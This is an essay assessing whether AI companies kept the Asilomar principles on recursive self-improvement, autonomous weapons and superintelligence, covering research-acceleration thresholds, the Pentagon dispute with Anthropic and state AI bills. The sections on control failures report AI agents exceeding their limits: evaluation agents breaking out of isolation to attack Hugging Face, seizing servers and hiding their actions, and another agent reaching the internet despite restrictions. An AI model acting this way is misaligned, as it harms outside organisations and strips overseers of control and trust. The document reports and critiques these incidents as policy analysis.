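| 5 November | METR's assessment of Anthropic | 1.9 times | About two years of progress in one |
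| 10 November | Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing | No figure | Threshold reached, judging by what Anthropic expects |

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* includes the September estimate. METR's figure was higher partly because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Anyone who looked only at public models could have missed the acceleration.

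None of this shows that AI can improve itself without people. But principle 22 applies to systems that "could" lead to rapid gains, and METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. Such gains are now a real possibility, whether or not today's models count as "designed" for self-improvement.

### The thresholds and what they trigger

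The main safeguard against runaway research is a threshold in a company's safety framework for how much AI contributes to research.

| Company | Thresholds for AI research | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | "High": as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical": fully automated AI research, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | At "High", stronger security. At "Critical", no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
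| Anthropic (2026) | A model that could replace all its researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of progress due in large part to AI | Monitors critical development work, researches security, tests alignment and reports publicly |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | AI that speeds up AI progress well beyond historical rates, or that could fully automate any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost | Stronger protection against theft of the model |
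| xAI (August 2025) | None | Nothing specific to AI research |

OpenAI's "Critical" level is the strictest of these because it would stop work the company wants to do. But one of its tests is met only after OpenAI has produced each new generation of models in a fifth of the usual time, for example four weeks, and kept up that speed for several months. After three months, it would already have made more than a year's progress at the 2024 pace. An alternative test, whether AI can do the work of a superhuman research scientist, could give an earlier warning.

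It is less clear whether OpenAI has reached its "High" level. An "automated research intern" sounds less capable than a mid-career engineer, but OpenAI's agents can do days' worth of human work on some tasks, and its researchers can run many at once. OpenAI announced that it had met its target of building the intern, but did not say in that post whether the system had also crossed the safety threshold. The two capabilities are similar, so a company that announces it has reached one should explain whether it has reached the other.

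Anthropic did declare that it had met a threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the company's stock market filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold by itself.

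Judging by expectation is sensible, because benchmarks only show a speed-up once the research behind it is finished. But outsiders can't check the judgement, because Anthropic redacted the forecasts for future models from METR's report and hasn't said which future models it had in mind. Zinner also found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom, so investors learned about the threshold before most of the public did.

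Other evidence also supports closer outside scrutiny. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with problems such as its sample size and framing. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the threshold of a twofold acceleration. Anthropic's private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, and the uncertainty was too large to reliably distinguish that from 2. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards "not crossed".

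At the threshold, Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" state, in which it records critical development work and uses AI to look for security threats from both people and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment. These are serious measures, but none of them requires Anthropic to stop. Its policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The February rewrite removed its promise to pause, and that matters most at this threshold, where a pause would be most useful.

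xAI's August 2025 framework dealt with loss of control mainly by measuring dishonesty, and it accepted a model that lied in fewer than half the cases on one test. A model can pass such a test and still speed up AI research enormously. Musk had signed principle 22 and was free to write a relevant threshold into his own company's policy, so it is hard to excuse the omission.

### When the controls failed

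Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have acted mainly to find out how the evaluation was scoring them. NDTV reported that they seized control of servers and tried to hide what they had done.

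On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. The delay is almost as worrying as the break-in, because a company can't stop its agents from doing something it hasn't noticed.

The attack tested the controls that a recursively self-improving AI system would need, although the agents weren't trying to improve themselves or build new models. OpenAI found that the agents had compromised its research infrastructure. If the company can't contain agents in an evaluation, it will find it harder to contain more capable agents that write its training code.

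In response, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service on which it ran training, then restored it with significant additional restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it found preliminary evidence that its new Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, so it moved work on that model to more secure environments. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

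OpenAI's figures for that month show how hard it is to slow research by restricting one model. The restrictions made work on the riskiest model safer, and in the week after 7 August, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the training OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. But computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the reduction. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these figures, since they weaken its own claim to have slowed down.

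Other companies had failures too. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, and it later paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) cites an AFP report that Google and Meta had also reported models doing unforeseen or forbidden things in testing. Some of the companies' models reached the internet and entered websites, without major consequences. In September, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that a different swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, an incident OpenAI had failed to disclose.

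### The September pause and the shelved model

OpenAI's strengthened controls failed again within weeks. On 20 September an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot despite restrictions on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run, and by 25 September it had said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

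This pause was much broader than the one in July. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. It is not known to have announced an end to the pause. METR's assignment at OpenAI in November concerned the company's largest reinforcement learning run, which suggests that some training had resumed, though the run may have taken place before the pause.

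Later in September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters. Of everything OpenAI did in 2026, this comes closest to a strict measure working as intended, because OpenAI found the problem itself and gave up a product launch over it. However, a company can still use an unreleased model for research, including building its successor, so internal use matters more than release for principle 22.

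OpenAI also proposed in September that training runs should need a safety case before they continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. At present, a run usually continues until someone finds a problem. Under the proposal, it would stop until someone had shown that it was safe to go on. The monitoring failure in July kept anyone from stopping the run, whereas under the proposal a similar failure would be a reason to stop. The weakness is that a company could write and approve its own safety case, so outside evaluators would need to see the evidence and be able to reject the argument.

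### Anthropic's waiting period

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the training delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

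Anthropic also adopted a rule that it must wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

A simple calculation gives an upper limit on how much this would help. METR found that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, or roughly one every six weeks. Suppose every new model has to help build the next, and each generation takes 42 days.

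| Waiting period | Days per generation | Generations per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 8.7 |
| 14 days | 56 | 6.5 |
| 60 days | 102 | 3.6 |
| 90 days | 132 | 2.8 |

The real effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. The longer periods would still give people useful time to study each model. Fourteen days is probably too short for a thorough assessment, since METR needed 11 weeks to examine Anthropic's acceleration, but it at least prevents a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

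A legal waiting period would also settle who decides what counts as strict. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it. He also thought large laboratories could use the rules to keep out competitors. This is a real risk, but leaving the decision to the companies is also risky, because they profit from the speed that the rule would limit.

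### The Future of Life Institute turns on Anthropic

The Future of Life Institute, which published the principles, no longer thinks controls chosen by companies are enough. On 28 September, its global policy director, Brakel (2026), responded to a joint statement on AI by heads of state with *We must pressure AI companies*. He urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research had made it safe. He also wanted governments to invest in ways to verify what AI hardware is doing, which a future agreement between the United States and China would need.

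The second statement, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published on 18 November, was harsher and aimed at one company. In it, Tegmark called Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies". He accused it of warning the public about extinction while boasting to investors that recursive self-improvement was its "competitive advantage". Aguirre wanted Anthropic to stop immediately and push for laws that would make its competitors stop too.

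Both had signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a coalition text whose contact addresses belong to the Center for AI Safety. It accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its commitments. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin and Roman Yampolskiy, who had defended principle 19 in 2017.

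FLI's charge of inconsistency has some merit. Anthropic has called for slower progress while its own has roughly doubled in speed, and it told investors about a threshold that ought to concern everybody. The claim that Anthropic is the most guilty is weaker. METR has measured the acceleration at Anthropic because Anthropic gave it access, and no comparable independent figure exists for OpenAI, Google or xAI. Competitors will learn to disclose less if critics punish the company that discloses the most.

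Anthropic is not known to have replied to the statement directly. Two weeks earlier, its co-founder Sam McCandlish had answered METR's report in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was "hard to say exactly how much", and promised new safety measures. Amodei's essay of 30 November also addressed the substance of the criticism, calling full recursive self-improvement with no human involvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was not satisfied, because he thinks even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate and that its racing encourages others to race.

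FLI now wants more than principle 22 requires. Because the principle does not ban self-improving AI, Anthropic could fall short of FLI's current position and still comply with the principle.

### Do the pauses count for or against the companies?

The pauses are evidence in OpenAI's favor. It stopped planned training, published data on how the pause affected its research, and later gave up a release even though its competitors are only a few months behind. Many companies respond to an accident by issuing a statement and carrying on. Principle 22 can't work unless developers are able to stop a training run, and OpenAI showed that it could.

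But Principle 22 requires strict measures for systems that "could" produce rapid gains, which means having controls in place to prevent accidents, not just pausing after one. OpenAI introduced many of its restrictions only after its agents had attacked another company. It restored its training service with tighter restrictions within weeks, so it could presumably have introduced some of them earlier. The repeat in September, after the extra work, shows that the July failure was not just an unlucky gap.

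Nobody can foresee every failure, so engineers in every field learn from accidents. This is reasonable for chatbots that give bad advice, but much less so for a system that improves itself, because a more capable version may exist before anyone understands what went wrong with the last one. OpenAI seems to accept this, since it admitted in September that it had not yet worked out how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

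### The verdicts on principles 22 and 21

Read literally, principle 22 cannot be tested yet, because no signatory's company has clearly finished a system "designed to recursively self-improve". That will change if OpenAI builds its automated researcher, though people could still dispute which safety and control measures count as "strict".

On the broad reading, the signatories' companies partly kept the principle. OpenAI and Google DeepMind set thresholds for AI research in advance, and OpenAI stopped work when its controls failed. But those controls failed repeatedly, OpenAI took too long to notice the worst failure, and xAI set no threshold for the risk. OpenAI's own verdict would change to "broken" if it restarted its most advanced training without the additional safeguards it promised, or if California proved that the company had knowingly run unsafe tests.

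Principle 21 requires planning "commensurate" with the expected impact of a risk. The strict reading can't be tested because nobody agrees on the impact, but on the broad reading, the companies broke the principle. Altman and Hassabis have both publicly warned about human extinction from AI. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction means about eight million expected deaths, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance above 10% within the next decade. A company that believed even the one-in-a-thousand figure would need a convincing safety plan before it started building towards AI that improves AI. OpenAI has set a date for its automated researcher, but it has not set one for knowing how to make full recursive self-improvement safe.

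The companies could again argue that less careful developers would continue without them. That might justify keeping up with competitors, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's target date has no public safety condition. OpenAI could say that it will build the automated researcher by March 2028 only if outside evaluators have first accepted its safety case.

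## Was an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons avoided?

Governments often defend new weapons the same way AI companies defend moving fast, by arguing that if they held back, someone more dangerous would not. This reasoning could lead to an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, which is the subject of Principle 18.

The signatories who explained the principle in 2017 had different concerns. Toby Walsh believed the race had already begun, and pointed to the swarms of drones that American forces were testing. In *Toby Walsh Interview* (Conn, 2017), he predicted that the weapons would be "very destabilizing" and that despots and terrorists would use them. Stefano Ermon, a Stanford computer scientist, said in *Stefano Ermon Interview* (Conn, 2017) that he did not want his own contributions to the field used to "develop weapons" or "start wars".

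Researchers can act on Ermon's purpose themselves by refusing the work, but Walsh's depends on governments. Anca Dragan told Conn that she assumed international treaties would be necessary. A company can affect an arms race only by selling to the participants or refusing to, and a refusal achieves little if a competitor sells the same thing.

Dan Weld had asked whose fault a race would be. Suppose country A builds 1.2 autonomous weapons for each one that country B has, and B builds 0.9 for each of A's. If A starts with 100, B builds 90, A goes up to 108, B to 97 and A to 117. B always has fewer weapons than A and can sincerely claim to be showing restraint, yet both arsenals keep growing because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. If B lowered its ratio to 0.8, the product would be 0.96 and both arsenals would shrink. So both countries cause the race, and either could end it, but A would have to accept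 a smaller lead or B would have to fall further behind.

### Three military uses of AI

Most public evidence about AI companies and the military has nothing to do with weapons that choose their own targets.

| Use | Who chooses the target | Example | Does principle 18 cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General military use | A person, if there is a target at all | Summarising intelligence or planning supplies | No |
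| Targeting support | AI suggests targets and a person decides | Lavender and The Gospel, which the Israeli army used in Gaza | Not on the strict reading |
| Autonomous weapon | The weapon, using its sensors | A drone that attacks anyone who matches a stored profile | Yes |

Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), a Romanian news report, warns against confusing systems such as Lavender with autonomous weapons. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, when, or where, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

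The second and third uses differ less than the table suggests. An officer who has ten seconds to approve each name on a long list formally makes the decision, but may in practice approve whatever the software recommends. Walsh's fear of weapons that can't tell soldiers from civilians is also a reason to worry about this kind of approval.

### Google's exclusion of weapons

Google had the clearest policy of any signatory's company. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and dozens resigned, according to Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Google decided not to renew the contract. On 7 June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that excluded weapons and other technologies meant to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people".

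Google's pledge went well beyond principle 18, since it covered weapons that people control as well as autonomous ones. It still allowed some military work. Pichai said that Google would continue to help armed forces with cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue (SpaceWar, *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons*, 2018). He called the principles "concrete standards" that would affect business decisions (Coldewey, *Google introduces 'AI principles' that prohibit its use in weapons*, 2018), but he didn't specify how anyone could hold Google to them (CBS News, *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*).

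Google removed the exclusion on 4 February 2025. Five days earlier, its website still listed four kinds of application it would not pursue: weapons, surveillance that broke accepted norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses that violated international law or human rights. Google replaced the list with a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). A weapons developer could make the same promise, and Senator Markey's office complained in a letter that the new language was vague.

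Demis Hassabis, who had signed the Asilomar Principles, co-wrote the blog post that accompanied the change. The post didn't mention the old promises, according to Fortune (2025). Jewish World Review reports that Hassabis and his co-author, James Manyika, explained the new policy by citing the wide spread of AI and the need for companies in democratic countries to serve government and national security clients.

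### OpenAI, xAI and the Pentagon's money

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted that phrase but kept a rule against using its products to develop weapons or harm people. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, an American weapons maker, to improve defences against attacking drones. This work falls outside principle 18 because shooting down a drone is not an attack on a person, though software that tracks a drone could help a weapon track other things.

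In June 2025 OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Google, xAI and Anthropic received agreements with the same ceiling in July. These sums are small for companies of this size, and the contracts covered AI for the Pentagon's work in general rather than any particular weapon. They show that all four companies were willing to work with the military, but not that any of them was building an autonomous weapon.

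### Anthropic's two limits

The dispute that tested these policies involved Anthropic, the only one of the four with no confirmed signatory in charge. The most detailed account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

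Dario Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Like Walsh's objection to "stupid AI", this argument would lose its force once the AI became reliable. Amodei did not argue that such weapons were wrong in principle or that they would cause an arms race.

The department held that the military, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in developing "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was true, Anthropic's limit would have restricted the department little for the time being. But a government can reasonably object to a supplier's veto even over something it has no current plan to do. Thayer (2026),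 in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier with control over lawful uses makes operations uncertain.

On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he threatened to designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with it. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, Max Tegmark said lawmakers should write such limits into law, so that safety would not depend on "a company's internal policy".

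### What the other three accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. The company said its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons, but the agreement applied this limit only where law or department policy already required human control. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't mean that a person must approve each strike. If the department loosened its policy, OpenAI's limit would loosen too. Amodei was a competitor who had just lost the department as a customer, but he identified a real weakness when he called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

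xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work the same month. Google's Gemini was already available on the department's AI platform, and a January memorandum from Hegseth required an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. Hegseth also told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns. He had an interest in exaggerating this, but none of the three is known to have risked its contract over autonomous weapons.

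### How the courts ruled

Anthropic sued under two laws and got different results. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. It also found that Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and couldn't alter or shut down a model once it was deployed, so the department had little reason to fear sabotage.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person". The majority reasoned that Anthropic could build its restrictions into Claude during training, so a defence system might "fail to engage" even if the company never touched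 it again. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled national security threats.

The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts, but an injunction blocks the wider ban. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court is not known to have decided.

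Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's Romanian news report *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. It still completed a record stock market listing on 19 November. The next day Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, complained on CNBC that Anthropic also refused "battlefield management" and weapons development, a longer list than the two limits in the court record. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) adds that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

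Anthropic's refusal didn't prevent the department from buying AI elsewhere, so it may not have slowed any arms race. But it showed that a large developer could refuse and stay in business, which makes it harder for the others to claim they had no choice.

### What states have done since 2017

In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, and presented it as an answer to China's advantage in numbers. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their operators, so each has a reason to build drones that can finish an attack without an operator. A UN panel reported in 2021 that such a drone may have hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020.

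Governments seldom reveal how much a person was involved in an attack, so it is hard to be certain whether any single attack was autonomous. But *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) quotes Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International as saying that reports of testing and deployment were growing.

Treaty talks have moved much more slowly. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed by consensus on elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons, but did not settle whether the agreement should be binding. Later that month, FLI co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers called for negotiations to begin.

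The member states met in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November but ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, although more than 100 states wanted one. The convention works by consensus, and Russia obstructed the talks while the United States did not support binding rules, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report relaying The Guardian.

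Instead, the states gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether to make it binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both are right, but two years is long compared with the weeks in which an army can update its drones' software.

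### Must democracies keep up?

Hassabis and Manyika wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". There is a serious argument for this. If an authoritarian state will build autonomous weapons anyway, engineers who refuse to help a democracy may only make that democracy more likely to be defeated. An invaded country can't be expected to fight with worse weapons on principle.

The reply is that arms races are always justified this way. In 2015 the US Deputy Defense Secretary, Robert Work, said that new AI and autonomous weapons were meant to keep "a continued military edge over China and Russia". Chinese or Russian officials could say the same about the United States. Each side may be sincere, and its preparations give the other more reason to prepare. This doesn't prove that a democracy should disarm, but it means the argument provides no basis for deciding when to stop arming.

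It also proves less than companies need it to. A democracy can lead in intelligence analysis, cyber defence and logistics while requiring a person to decide on each attack on people. It can also arm itself and support a treaty. Ukraine, which has better reasons than most countries to want every available weapon, was among the states that supported or were open to a binding protocol in Geneva. The pressure to automate is harder to resist when a battle is so fast that waiting for a human decision means losing. A rule that binds only one side would be difficult to keep in such a battle, so Dragan was right to expect that treaties would be needed.

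### The verdict on principle 18

An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons has probably not been avoided. The major military powers are developing them with each other in mind, and no binding agreement limits them. Governments bear most of the responsibility.

On the strict reading, the companies' compliance with Principle 18 can't be tested, because the principle sets no duty for companies and the facts that might show whether they contributed to the arms race are secret. No signatory's company is publicly known to have supplied the AI for a weapon that selects and attacks people on its own.

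On the broad reading, the companies partly kept the principle. Google gave up a contract and excluded weapons for more than six years, and OpenAI banned military use until 2024. Both then dropped these rules voluntarily, before the Pentagon began threatening suppliers. One argument for calling the principle "broken" is that Anthropic showed refusing was possible. But the evidence against the signatories' companies mostly concerns what they now permit, not weapons they have built. "Broken" would be the right verdict if one of their models turned out to be choosing human targets without a person's approval.

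## Is superintelligence being pursued for everyone, and have its developers respected the political process?

Hassabis's argument that democracies should lead in AI is in some tension with principle 23, under which superintelligence should benefit "all humanity rather than one state or organization". A company that asks one government to help it win has to explain how everyone else will benefit. Two other principles also apply to the company's dealings with that government and its voters. Under principle 17, power over advanced AI should "respect and improve" civic processes, and under principle 3, there should be "constructive and healthy exchange" between AI researchers and policy-makers.

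### What superintelligence is supposed to be for

No company is known to have built superintelligence, but several companies with a signatory at or near the top are trying to. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that in September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". This change in terminology doesn't bring existing chatbots under principle 23.

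| Company | Stated purpose | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI that benefits all of humanity | A board that the OpenAI Foundation appoints |
| Google DeepMind | Building AI responsibly to benefit humanity | Google's parent company, where the two founders hold most of the votes |
| xAI | Understanding the universe | Musk, through SpaceX |
| Safe Superintelligence | A safe superintelligence, as its only product | Sutskever, his colleagues and private investors |
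| Microsoft AI | A "humanist" superintelligence that serves people | Microsoft's board and shareholders |

xAI's purpose doesn't mention people at all. Musk has argued that a very curious AI would want to preserve humanity because a universe with people in it is more interesting. This is a guess about what such a system would want, and it includes no plan for sharing the benefits.

Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that it might be easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient life than one that cares only about humans. He expected the AI itself to be sentient. This aim may be noble, but it is not obviously a "widely shared" ideal, since many people doubt that software could ever have interests.

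OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's stated purposes match principle 23 almost word for word. The principle covers who benefits, but not who is in control. The American military built GPS, and anyone with a phone can use it, but the United States alone controls it and deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000. A superintelligence could likewise benefit everyone for as long as its owner chose. Altman seems to recognise this danger, since he wrote in 2025 that superintelligence should not be too concentrated in any person, company or country.

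### Asking one country to win

The companies describe their purpose differently when they write to the US government. In February 2025 the White House invited comments on a national plan for AI, and OpenAI and Google sent theirs in March. OpenAI urged the government to ensure that American-led AI prevailed over AI built under the Chinese Communist Party, and asked for relief from state laws. Google complained that policy-makers had paid too much attention to the risks of AI and too little to the harm bad regulation does to national competitiveness. The White House published the plan that July under the title *Winning the Race*.

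Companies choose arguments that will appeal to their readers, so these submissions are imperfect evidence of what company leaders believe, but they still have effects. In September 2026, Trump said the race with China would have no "second place" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The two countries had just agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, but he saw little reason to cooperate further while America was ahead. Companies that had spent years describing AI as a contest between nations should have expected a president to agree with them.

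A developer could want its own country to be first and still want everyone to benefit, if it believes that an American superintelligence would be shared and a Chinese one would not. But people in the other 190 or so countries have to trust that it would be shared, and they have no vote in American elections. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* reports that China has called for a global AI organisation open to all countries. China has its own interest in this, but the proposal as written is closer to principle 23 than a plan to build superintelligence first.

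### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only once scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and there was "strong public buy-in". FLI's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full text.

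The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from left and right. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The signature count on the Future of Life Institute's website has since passed 106,000.

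Of the people who signed the Asilomar principles in 2017, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, also signed the later call for a ban on superintelligence. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* lists Bengio beside Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field. Altman, Musk and Suleyman did not sign the call, and Hassabis, Legg and Sutskever are not known to have signed it. Amodei is not known to have signed either text. Prominent Asilomar signatories who work at universities asked for a ban, and those who run companies building superintelligence did not.

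Refusing to sign doesn't break principle 23, which sets conditions on superintelligence without forbidding it. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had also given a reason in *Governance of superintelligence*, a May 2023 OpenAI post. They thought stopping superintelligence would take something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail.

But in the same post they wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits of AI systems, which is close to "strong public buy-in". They admitted they didn't know how to organise such a decision, and OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments. The grants were a good idea on a tiny scale, and OpenAI has not made its work on superintelligence depend on any public decision.

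The public would probably oppose developing superintelligence for now. A commenter on *Statement on Superintelligence*, a forum repost by plex (2025), quoted a poll in which 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. A year later, 52% of registered voters in a CNBC survey wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress passed rules, and 32% wanted them to continue, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

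Public consent matters more for superintelligence than for most inventions. Inventors don't usually need permission from a majority, and many useful technologies were unpopular at first, but people who distrust a new medicine can decline to take it. If superintelligence went as badly as Altman and Hassabis have warned it could, people who never wanted it would suffer along with everyone else.

### Three state bills

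Legislators in California and New York tried to write rules for frontier developers, and the companies took different sides.

| Bill | Main requirements | Result | OpenAI | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Safety plans for the most expensive models; the attorney general could sue | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Opposed it | Google and Meta opposed it; Musk supported it; Anthropic cautiously favoured the amended bill |
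| California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Newsom signed it in September 2025 | Asked him to let companies comply through federal or European rules | Anthropic endorsed it |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety plans and prompt incident reports | Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 | Voiced support once she had signed | Anthropic did the same |

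A company's opposition to these bills is not proof that it violated either principle, though some critics treat it as proof of contempt for the political process. Telling legislators that a bill is bad is part of that process, and it can be the kind of exchange that principle 3 describes. The signatories themselves disagreed about SB 1047, with Bengio, Russell and Musk for it and Yann LeCun against it, and that disagreement doesn't show that either side abandoned the principles. Musk's support counts in his favour, because the bill would have applied to xAI.

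It is fairer to judge a company that rejects a rule by whether it supports the alternative it claims to prefer. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 mainly because it thought the federal government should regulate frontier AI. That is a respectable view, since 50 different sets of rules would be a burden. But in its March 2025 comments, OpenAI asked the federal government for relief from state laws in exchange for a voluntary partnership. If Congress blocks state rules without passing its own, there will be no binding rules.

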